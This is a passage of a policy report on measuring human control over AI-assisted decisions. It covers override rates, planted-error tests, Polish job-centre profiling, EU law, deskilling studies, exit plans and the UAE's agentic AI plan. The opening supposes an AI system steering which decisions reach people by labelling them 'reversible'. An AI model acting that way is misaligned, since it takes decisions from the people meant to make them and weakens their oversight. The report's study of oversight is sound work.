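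Somebody also has to judge which decisions belong behind the first boundary. If an AI system does this, it has a form of agenda control, because a decision it labels "reversible" will never reach the people who are supposed to make it. People could check a random sample of the labels, but they would need to understand the work well enough to recognise a mistake.

A larger difficulty is that an institution can become dependent on AI through decisions that are each easy to reverse. An office could reopen any one of its 200,000 rulings, so an AI system might make all of them without crossing the first boundary. Dismissing 360 caseworkers would be hard to reverse, but a human director would make that decision. Shu and Wei's rule would protect the office from this dependence only if it also applied to the people who decide how much to delegate.

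## Overrides and planted errors: whether human reviewers still decide

The override rate is the share of an AI system's recommendations that human reviewers change. Boudreaux lists a fall in this rate among the signs that people are losing control of decisions, and Shu and Wei also suggest counting how often people overrule AI systems. The rate is easy to collect because software can record every change, but it is hard to interpret. An accepted recommendation looks the same in the record whether the caseworker checked it and found it right, had no time to check it, or trusted the computer too readily, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

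### How Poland sorted unemployed people

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a computer score to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. The score came from a fixed formula with no machine learning, so the case is evidence about how staff treat computer advice in general.

The formula used the answers to 24 questions. The software filled in eight of them, such as age, sex and education, from existing records. A counsellor asked the other 16 in an interview and ticked the answers on a list that the unemployed person could not see. The software assigned up to eight points to an answer or combination of answers. It then determined the person's profile from two totals, one for "distance from the labour market" and one for readiness to work.

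AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, reports in *Poland* that between 2% and 5% of people were in the first profile, for those likely to find work quickly. About two thirds were in the second, which gave access to the widest range of help. The remaining 30% or so were in the third, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction. They were formally eligible for special programmes, but job centres had little to offer them.

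Counsellors had the final say and could change any profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) reports that they did so in 0.58% of cases, based on the labour ministry's 2015 data. AlgorithmWatch puts the figure at just under 1 in 100. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) later put it below 4%. The sources may cover different periods, but by any of these figures counsellors left more than 96% of profiles unchanged.

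Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. Each counsellor had 234 unemployed people on average in 2014, so a 0.58% rate of change works out to between one and two people per counsellor. Many counsellors had therefore overruled the computer, but hardly any did so regularly.

### Why counsellors left the score alone

Counsellors could accept the computer's profile without further work, but had to type a justification if they changed it. The software also warned them that it recorded all changes, and the ministry could inspect those changes. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked time to consider the result in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

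The average interview took 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. One understaffed office profiled 60 to 70 people a day, at about seven minutes each. If justifying a change in writing took 15 minutes there, each change would have taken as long as about two interviews.

These pressures differ from automation bias, because a counsellor could distrust the score and still leave it unchanged. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same scheme, argues that earlier research on oversight focused on people's mental limitations and neglected their working conditions. It finds that policy, the organisation, professional standards and the technology all affect how well front-line staff supervise a system. Training on automation bias would probably have helped Polish counsellors little,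 because they had four minutes per person.

The override rate also missed some of the counsellors' influence. The list of 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work did not include homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person if the main problem was the lack of an address. Some made sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Counsellors could often steer the result through the answers they ticked, without the software recording an override. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude that the interviews involved a great deal of judgement that the computer records did not show.

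That influence did not necessarily help the unemployed. The ministry's training material told counsellors that they could change a profile if a person's attitude seemed to contradict their answers. An override could therefore be a well-founded correction or the result of a counsellor disliking someone's manner, and the unemployed person had no formal way to appeal against either.

Ministry officials had much more influence over the results than the counsellors did. They first adjusted the formula so that about 60% of people would fall into the second profile and 20% into each of the others, and in 2015 they changed the targets to 70% and 15%. They estimated that the new version would affect more than a tenth of unemployed people. That is at least 17 times the share of profiles that counsellors changed by hand.

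The counsellors' overrides did not end the scheme. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. The Human Rights Commissioner took the matter to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in a statute which personal data the tool could use. The government abolished profiling in 2019. As with Robodebt, the agencies could stop using the score because they still had staff to deal with the public.

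### One override rate, two kinds of reviewer

An override rate alone does not show how well reviewers catch errors. In a hypothetical case, an AI system makes 10,000 recommendations, 200 of which are wrong, and reviewers override 100 of the 10,000, a rate of 1%. If all 100 are wrong, the reviewers catch half of the errors. If they choose the 100 at random, they catch about 2 errors, since 2% of all recommendations are wrong, and override about 98 correct recommendations.

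| What reviewers do | Overrides | Errors caught | Correct results spoilt | Wrong results after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Override only errors | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Override at random | 100 | 2 | 98 | 296 |
| Override at random, more often | 1,000 | 20 | 980 | 1,160 |

Overriding decisions at random leaves more mistakes than not reviewing them at all. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* similarly argues that human oversight under European law may fail to protect people, and could even make things worse, unless someone keeps assessing whether it works.

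A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose a new version of the system makes only 50 errors in 10,000 and reviewers catch 40 of them. The override rate falls from 1% to 0.4%, although the reviewers now catch 80% of errors instead of 50%.

The override rate and an independent estimate of the error rate together set an upper limit on the share of errors that reviewers could have corrected by overriding the system. If 5% of Polish profiles had been wrong, the counsellors' overrides, which changed 0.58% of profiles, could have corrected at most 12% of the errors. But nobody could calculate the real limit, because nobody had established what a correct profile was. The ministry had adjusted the formula to produce groups of a chosen size without testing whether it identified what each person needed.

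### Planting errors

In a planted-error test, an office inserts known mistakes among an AI system's recommendations to see how many of them reviewers catch. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. A benefits office might take 100 old claims for which a tribunal has settled the correct answer, attach a wrong recommendation to each, and mix them into the caseworkers' normal work. In the example, the careful reviewers would catch about 50 of the 100 errors and the random ones about 1.

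The office also needs to know how often reviewers change correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The office can include some settled claims with the correct recommendation attached and count how many the reviewers change.

An office can distinguish careful reviewers from random ones by planting ten errors and deciding beforehand that catching two or more counts as a pass. Reviewers who catch half of all errors would fail about 1.1% of the time, and those who override 1% of decisions at random would pass about 0.4% of the time.

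Estimating the catch rate accurately requires more planted errors. If reviewers catch a share *p* of *n* planted errors, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a catch rate near 50%, the office needs about 96 planted errors to get within 10 percentage points and 385 to get within 5. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40% after a change in working conditions, it needs nearly 400 planted errors under each set of conditions.

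An office with 200,000 claims a year can manage such numbers, but only to judge the office as a whole. Measuring each of 400 caseworkers to within 10 percentage points would take about 38,400 planted errors, equal to nearly a fifth of the annual caseload. The office should spread a smaller test across many caseworkers, because reviewers differ and the results from only five would mostly reflect how those five perform.

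An office could instead ask experts to recheck ordinary claims, but if 2% of the recommendations are wrong, they would have to recheck 5,000 claims to find 100 errors. Planting errors takes much less work. Rechecking only the overrides takes even less, and it would expose the random reviewers in the example, since 98 of their 100 changes would be mistakes. However, it would not show how many errors the reviewers had missed.

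Planted errors can give a misleading result if they are too easy to spot. A recommendation that gives a claimant's age as 190 tests only whether the caseworker is paying attention. Past rulings that tribunals overturned would make better test cases, although they exclude mistakes that nobody challenged. The office should plant wrongful refusals as well as wrongful approvals, since staff under pressure to save money may be better at spotting wrongful approvals.

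Reviewers may also become more alert if they see many more mistakes than usual. Adding 100 planted errors to 10,000 ordinary recommendations raises the error rate from 2% to about 3%, which reviewers may not notice, but adding 2,000 would raise it to about 18%. Somebody also has to intercept every planted case before a letter goes out, or the test will harm claimants.

### Time, evidence and the cost of disagreeing

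Suppose that in the benefits office's third year, caseworkers have three minutes for each file and catch 5% of planted errors. From that result alone, the director could not tell whether they are careless, overworked or unable to see what is wrong. She could find out by randomly varying their working conditions during the test.

In a test with 400 planted errors, caseworkers might get three minutes per case for half of them and 20 minutes per case for the other half. Comparing the two groups of 200 would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 percentage points in the catch rate. If the rate rose from 5% to 45% with more time, lack of time would be the main problem. If it hardly changed, hiring more reviewers on the same terms would probably waste money.

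The effect of access to evidence needs a separate test. If the system has misread a doctor's report and the caseworker sees only the system's summary, the caseworker won't find the mistake, however much time they have. The test could show half of the caseworkers the report itself and the other half only the summary.

The director could also vary how much effort it takes to disagree. Polish counsellors had to justify a change but not an agreement, so agreeing was always quicker. One group of caseworkers could work under that rule while another gave a short reason for every decision. Recording overrides is harder to give up, because a regulator needs the record to calculate the override rate. But knowing that their changes were recorded seems to have discouraged the Polish counsellors from making them. An office might reduce this effect by reporting overrides by team, without individual names.

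The director can use the same 400 planted errors for all three comparisons. There are eight combinations of time, evidence and rules on giving reasons, so each would get 50 errors. This works well if the effect of each condition doesn't depend on the other two. If extra time helps only caseworkers who can see the full report, the director would need a larger test to measure that.

Analysts in the experiment by Herdağdelen and colleagues followed an AI agent on 86% of the analytical choices, though some would have chosen the same option anyway. If the agent's advice determined a share *s* of the choices and the analysts agreed with it by chance on half of the rest, then *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 0.86, so *s* is 72%. That is a strong influence on people who knew the subject. But both options were defensible, so the experiment did not test whether the analysts would have noticed a mistake. The same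 design with one wrong option would be a planted-error test.

It also suggests asking caseworkers to rule on some claims before they see the system's recommendation. Suppose their rulings differ from the system's in 20% of those claims, but they override only 1% of recommendations when they see them first. The gap would show how much seeing the recommendation first changes their decisions, but not whether it improves them. If the system is more accurate than the caseworkers, some of those changes are improvements.

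Human review can work when reviewers examine the evidence themselves, as the tribunal that rejected Robodebt's income averaging did. Its members examined individual debts that someone had challenged, whereas a caseworker with three minutes has to find the doubtful cases herself. The tribunal's record therefore supports giving reviewers a proper case to consider, but it does not show that they would find errors among 10,000 routine recommendations.

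### When a score is already the decision

The question of whether the human reviewer or the computer decides also arises in European data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation might try to avoid this rule by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends.

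The leading case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It said its business partners made the actual decisions.

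In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The judges also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA, the agency that produced the score, would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank generally did not have the information to explain it.

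Such scoring is therefore forbidden unless it is necessary for a contract, a national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

The CJEU set no numerical threshold for when a bank draws strongly on a score. A regulator could start with the share of low-scoring applicants whom the bank refused, but a high share would not prove that the bank drew strongly on the score. If the bank refused 970 of 1,000 low-scoring applicants, its staff might have refused 950 of them on other grounds without seeing the score.

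A better measure would compare applicants just above and just below the bank's usual cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 50, and the bank lends to 60% of applicants who score 51 but 3% of those who score 49. The two groups should be almost equally creditworthy, so the difference must come mostly from the score. A regulator could calculate this from records the bank already has, without planting any errors.

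The comparison measures how much people rely on a score, not whether they should. A bank that always followed an excellent score would be as dependent on it as a bank that always followed a bad one. A bank could also appear less dependent by overruling the score at random, which would be worse for its customers. A planted-error test would reveal this, because the bank's staff would miss most of the errors.

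The Polish scheme would be hard to judge under this test. By the ministry's figures, counsellors left more than 99% of profiles unchanged, so the score seems to have played a determining role. But counsellors also supplied two thirds of the answers, so a lawyer could argue that the processing was not solely automated. In SCHUFA's case, nobody disputed whether the processing was solely automated.

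*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), offers organisations tools for judging when human involvement is meaningful. It draws on guidelines, research, court decisions and the experience of the authority's staff. A reviewer's catch rate, the share of planted errors they notice, would be useful evidence for this assessment, since a reviewer who almost never notices an error is hardly intervening in a meaningful way.

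### The oversight duty in Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. In AP's reading, the article treats human involvement as protection against the negative effects of algorithmic decisions.

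This duty was to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and credit. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the delay covers all of Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3. Those sections also require organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

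Article 22 of the GDPR already applies and covers any kind of automated processing. Article 14 of the AI Act covers only AI, and the Act's definition of AI probably excludes simple formulas whose rules were written by people. Article 14 would then not cover Poland's score or Robodebt's averaging, although both did what critics of AI worry about.

Where Article 14 applies, it should make oversight easier to measure. Rules requiring automatic logging start on the same dates, so a regulator could ask for override rates and perhaps the time staff spend on each case. The regulator could also check whether reviewers can see the underlying evidence and whether an override takes effect before the decision does, and ask the office for the results of a planted-error test.

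The regulator for a benefits office would usually be a national authority. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, lets the European Commission's AI Office order access to AI systems, demand explanations and require companies to keep data. But the Office has exclusive responsibility mainly for systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model and for those built into very large online platforms. An organisation that uses such a system falls under this responsibility only if it, or another part of the same business, is also the provider.

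Article 14 does not mention planted errors or set a minimum catch rate. An office could train its caseworkers, warn them about automation bias and give them a working override button, and they might still catch only one planted error in a hundred. A regulator could decide what rate is good enough by giving the same claims to caseworkers who have no AI recommendation and counting their errors. If those caseworkers wrongly refuse 4% of valid claims and the AI system with its reviewers wrongly refuses 1%, claimants are better off with the system, even if the reviewers contribute little. If they do contribute little, the office should stop describing them as a safeguard. It would also have to repeat the comparison regularly, because people who only approve a computer's work may lose the skill to do it themselves.

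## Skill tests and exit plans: whether people could take the work back

The best-known evidence that people lose skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopies at four Polish clinics. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found that doctors working without AI detected growths that could become cancer in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. Later studies have not found the same loss. Even a real loss would not show that an institution was unable to take its work back, because that also depends on how fast skill returns, how many people have it, and whether the institution can manage without its AI supplier.

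### Nineteen doctors in four clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The AI system in this study marked suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

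The clinics introduced the system at the end of 2021. After that, the examination date determined whether the system was on, so the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the introduction with those from roughly the three months after. They excluded each clinic's first 100 examinations after the system arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

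| Examinations | Number | With at least one adenoma | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, on days without it | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, on days with it | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. However, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. The doctors found six cancers before they had AI and eight on the later days without it, too few to compare.

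### Why the comparison cannot settle the cause

The clinics switched the AI on and off by date, which can show whether it helps on the day but not whether months of use changed the doctors, because they all used it. The researchers would also have needed a comparison group of doctors who worked through the same months without ever using AI. If the rate at those doctors' clinics had fallen from 28% to 24% over the same winter, four points of the six-point drop would have had a cause other than AI use.

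Another cause is plausible. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long each inspection took, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come.

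The detection rate on days with AI adds to the doubt, because it was lower than the doctors' rate without AI a few months earlier. In a randomised trial elsewhere, the same device had raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If it helped that much in Poland and the doctors had lost no skill, a rate of 25.3% with AI would imply about 21% without it, which is close to the 22.4% observed. A change in the patients could therefore explain the whole fall. The Polish figures also fit an explanation suggested by Budzyń and colleagues, that the trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors in them had already become worse at working without it.

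The fall was also uneven. Among the five female doctors, the rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while among the fourteen men it went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate fell most at the two clinics where it had been highest at the start. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since unusually good three-month periods tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

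In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a less alarming interpretation, that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may pay more attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel lining. They argued that this "skill reallocation" becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is unavailable or wrong. The Polish team replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that the next step was rigorous trials.

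### Norway and Japan

The closest thing to such a trial so far is a Norwegian study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. It counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that needs no laboratory test. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both this study and the Polish one.

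| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes both a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so the study could have missed a modest loss. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and an average of about 17 months passed between their first and third phases. Ordinary progress in that time could have hidden some harm from the AI.

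Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the Polish doctors were tested without AI, they were still using it on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary, which would make it easier to take the work back. The trial cannot confirm this, because nobody tested the Norwegian doctors without AI during the second phase. They may have lost skill and recovered it, or never lost any. The AI did not improve the experienced doctors' results, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill.

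In Japan, Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies without AI kept improving over three years in which they also used it, especially among those who were already good. One commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), noted that in the same data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI. The letter suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, the detection rate is a poor measure of the skill that matters most, and a hospital that tracked only it could miss a serious decline.

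The evidence that AI causes lasting loss of skill is therefore weak for colonoscopy and weaker for other kinds of work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

### How fast skill comes back

Researchers have studied skill loss in aviation for much longer, because a crew may have only minutes to take over from an autopilot. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation turned off. The pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even though only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells pilots how to steer turned off.

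The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually does for them. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, 15 of the 16 made at least one significant error. Seven misjudged when to abandon the landing. When the researchers made all the airspeed readings wrong, 15 pilots came close to stalling. Those who said they practised handling puzzling instruments in regular training did no better, possibly because such training covers only a few familiar failures.

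Judging a disability claim is more like navigating than holding an aircraft level. A caseworker has to keep track of what the evidence has established and notice when something does not fit. If the comparison holds, these skills are the most at risk, and a drill that repeats the same few problems may do little to protect them. But Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before they began using automation, so some of the errors may not reflect lost skill.

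Older research suggests that people regain a skill much faster than they first learned it. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019) reviewed studies mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s. In one from 1971, commercial pilots whose skills had declined needed 25 minutes of teaching on the ground and 1.5 hours in the air to become proficient again. Private pilots needed 50 minutes and 2.5 hours. A 1972 review found that people typically returned to their former level in fewer than half the practice sessions their original training had taken. How well people had first learned a skill was the best predictor of how much of it they kept.

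Gawron's review also covers studies of whether a little regular practice is enough. In 1967, researchers compared military pilots who flew as their main duty with those who flew only to stay proficient. The second group had more weaknesses, particularly after two years or more. A 1973 survey of US Army aviators suggested that it would be cheaper and more effective to excuse such pilots from flying altogether and retrain them when they were needed. This works only if there is time to retrain. An airline crew has none, so the US aviation regulator tells airlines to keep their pilots practising. According to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, investigators of the 2009 Air France crash over the Atlantic listed a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the causes. A benefits office with a year's notice could retrain its staff instead of keeping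 them in practice.

Most of the research Gawron reviewed concerns people who had stopped practising a task, often students following a moving target in a laboratory. People who supervise a machine still see the work every day, which might preserve some of their skill or give them false confidence in it. So the finding that retraining takes less than half the original effort is reasonable only as a starting assumption for an office.

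### Enough people, soon enough

The Polish study measured the skill of individual doctors. The clinics could still operate without AI, and completed 648 examinations while the system was off. Even if AI caused the whole fall in detection, the clinics had kept the staff, rooms and equipment to carry on, though they found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000.

The benefits office in its fifth year has the opposite problem. Its remaining 40 caseworkers might be excellent, but at 500 claims a year each, they can decide only 20,000 of the 200,000 that arrive annually. Suppose the director switches the AI system off at once. A hundred former caseworkers agree to return and need five months of retraining, and 260 new recruits need a year of training.

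| Period | Working caseworkers | Claims added to the backlog each month | Backlog at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–5 | 40 | 15,000 | 75,000 |
| Months 6–12 | 140 | 10,833 | About 151,000 |
| From month 13 | 400 | 0 | About 151,000 |

After a year the office has all 400 caseworkers again, but they can only keep up with new claims. With another 40 people, it would need about seven and a half years to clear the backlog. Even this example is optimistic, because it ignores the time the first 40 would spend teaching. The director would do better to keep the system running while she recruits and to hand claims back as caseworkers become ready. She can do that only if the supplier is willing to continue for another year.

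### The duty to plan an exit

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, 2022), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to have exit strategies for services from technology suppliers that support critical or important functions. A firm must be able to leave the contract without disrupting its business, breaching regulatory requirements or harming its service to clients. Its exit plan must be documented, "sufficiently tested" and reviewed periodically. The plan must also identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move its data. An AI system that a bank buys as a service would normally fall under DORA.

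According to *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026) by Orbiq, which sells compliance software, more detailed rules require a bank to have a separate exit plan for each arrangement, based on plausible scenarios and reasonable assumptions. The timetable must fit the exit terms in the contract, which must oblige the supplier to continue the service during an adequate transition period. Tests should cover both an orderly exit and a service that fails without warning and stays down.

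A useful test would therefore compare the time the bank needs to move with the time it has. If the contract guarantees 12 months of continued service and a trial move of one branch's data suggests that the full move would take 18, the plan fails, however thorough it looks. The Post Office repeatedly extended its contract with Fujitsu because it had not resolved such a gap in advance.

Banks' own figures suggest that many outsourcing contracts would be hard to exit. In February 2024 the European Central Bank (ECB) reported that 5% of banks' contracts for critical functions with suppliers outside their own group were impossible to move to another supplier, and 20% were impossible to bring back in-house. A later ECB analysis, which weighted contracts by budget, found that 82% of outsourced critical functions were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. Of those, 95% were also difficult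 or impossible to bring back in-house, which amounts to about 78% of the total budget. The figures cover all kinds of outsourcing, and "difficult" may mean anything from a month of disruption to a decade of it.

There is much less evidence on how exit plans perform. Orbiq's *Free DORA Exit Strategy Template (2026)* claims that early inspections led by the ECB repeatedly found plans that were too generic and had never been tested, but Orbiq sells a remedy and so has an interest in saying this. Finextra's *ECB warns banks on outsourcing risks* reports that, before DORA applied, the ECB found that more than 10% of contracts for critical functions broke the relevant rules, and that banks had not audited 60% of those contracts in three years. This suggests that some banks supervise their suppliers poorly, but not that their exit plans would fail. The best evidence would compare the time and money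 that plans predicted with what real exits took, but no regulator seems to have published such a comparison.

An exit plan that fully complies with DORA might not return any decisions to people, because a bank can meet the requirement by showing that it could replace one supplier's AI system with another's. The requirement also does not cover a system that the bank built and runs itself. It protects banks from dependence on a particular supplier, whereas a benefits office might need protection from dependence on any AI system.

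### Two companies that brought people back

Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system to answer calls. The staff union challenged the decision, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank had to offer staff overtime and have managers answer phones. About a month later, in August, the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant, and let the workers keep them.

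In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, but the assistant still handled most conversations.

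Neither company appears to have published what its reversal cost. Both could reverse easily. The bank reversed its decision while most of the affected workers were still available, and Klarna could hire from a large pool of people who had done similar work for other companies. In these respects, both companies resemble the benefits office in its second year. If every employer had replaced its customer service staff a decade earlier, Klarna would have had to train its recruits from scratch.

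### Designing a restoration test

An institution can switch off its AI system for a restoration test to find out how hard it would be for people to take the work back. This would be one way to follow RAND's advice to benchmark reversibility.

The benefits office could choose a tenth of new claims at random and turn off everything the AI system provides for them, including summaries, drafts and recommendations. Over 12 weeks that would be about 4,600 claims. The office should report the first two weeks separately, because they show what would happen in an emergency, while the later weeks show how far staff regain their skills with practice. It should also decide in advance what counts as a pass.

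| What to record | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time to resume | Days until staff decide claims as fast as they arrive | They have not managed it by week 12 |
| Backlog | Claims past the normal waiting time, counted weekly | It is still growing after staff have had time to practise |
| Error rate | Experts recheck a sample of claims decided with and without AI, without knowing which is which | Clearly more errors without AI |
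| Cost | Wages, overtime and training per claim | The cost for all 200,000 claims would exceed the budget for a return |
| Staff able to do the work | People who reach the required standard unaided, listed by when they trained | Nearly all of them trained before the AI system arrived |

Measuring the error rate takes a fairly large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, experts would need to recheck about 1,100 claims from each group. An afternoon's drill with 50 claims would be too small to detect that rise reliably. The office would also have to keep measuring its results with AI, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend for hospitals, so that it could compare them with the drill's results.

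Claimants should not suffer because of the test. The office could let the AI system process the test claims without showing staff the results, and use those results if delays became harmful. However, keeping the system running in the background does not test whether the office could work without the supplier. To test that, the office should cut off the supplier's access completely for a day or two and check whether staff can still open files, find the rules and send letters.

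### What a passed test can hide

The office could pass this test and still be unable to return to human decisions. Its 40 caseworkers can handle only a tenth of the claims, so they might decide the test claims quickly and accurately while nobody was left to handle the other 180,000 a year. The director would need to multiply the staff time used by ten and work out where the other 360 people would come from. The test is also weak evidence of staff's willingness to take the work back, since people who cooperate with a 12-week trial may resist a permanent change.

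Another danger is that the people who pass the test will retire. The Polish doctors had learned their job long before AI arrived, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to pilots who never mastered manual flying. There is little evidence on people who learn with AI from the start. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with computer-aided detection improved trainees' later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

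Suppose 30 of the office's 40 caseworkers trained before the AI system arrived and decide 96% of claims correctly without it, while the other 10 trained afterwards and decide 85% correctly. Together they score about 93% and pass a test that requires 90%. Eight years later, 25 of the older group have retired and people trained with AI have taken their places. The office now scores about 86% and fails, although no individual has become worse. If the director had reported the two groups separately in the first test, she could have seen this coming while she still had 30 people who could teach the others.

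## The United Arab Emirates' plan to run half of government services on AI agents

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) intends to move half of its federal government's work to AI agents by 2028. Most of the agents are not in use yet, so officials can still measure how people do the work without them. Researchers elsewhere have often started too late to make this kind of measurement. For example, nobody tested the Boeing 747 pilots before they began using automation, so researchers could not tell how much skill the pilots had lost.

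### The announcement and its changing words

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced the plan in April 2026. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes his aim of moving 50% of government sectors and services to AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making" within two years. He added that AI models can already carry out a series of actions "without human intervention".

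Two years from the announcement is April 2028, but officials have kept repeating "within two years" without giving a date. A minister spoke of "the next two years" in June, according to Sharjah24's *UAE targets 50% adoption of agentic AI across government by 2028* (2026), and the crown prince of Dubai repeated the two-year wording in late November. Counting from his statement would extend the deadline by seven months.

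The description of the target has also changed. In May, the target was for half of government processes to use models capable of "making decisions independently" (Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026)). When the Cabinet approved the full strategy on 25 November, the target was "models supported by Agentic AI" (WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026)). The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) calls the same technology "assistive AI", probably because it translated the Arabic term differently.

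An office where software drafts letters and an officer makes the decisions would meet the November target but not the April one. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of Reem Finance, said in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that 50% is achievable if the figure includes services that AI only assists. He thought problems of trust and accountability still held back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

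### What an agent may decide alone

In October, Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, gave the clearest account of the plan's limits. Officials had mapped every government service and found that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI. They were not considering AI for the other 30% because the risk of a mistake was too high, according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. He also drew a "red line" against agents making any decision that affects a person's livelihood. Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) reports that he gave passport renewal as an example of a suitable task. He said the red line applied "especially at this point", which suggests it could change, and WAM's summary of the strategy six weeks later does not mention it.

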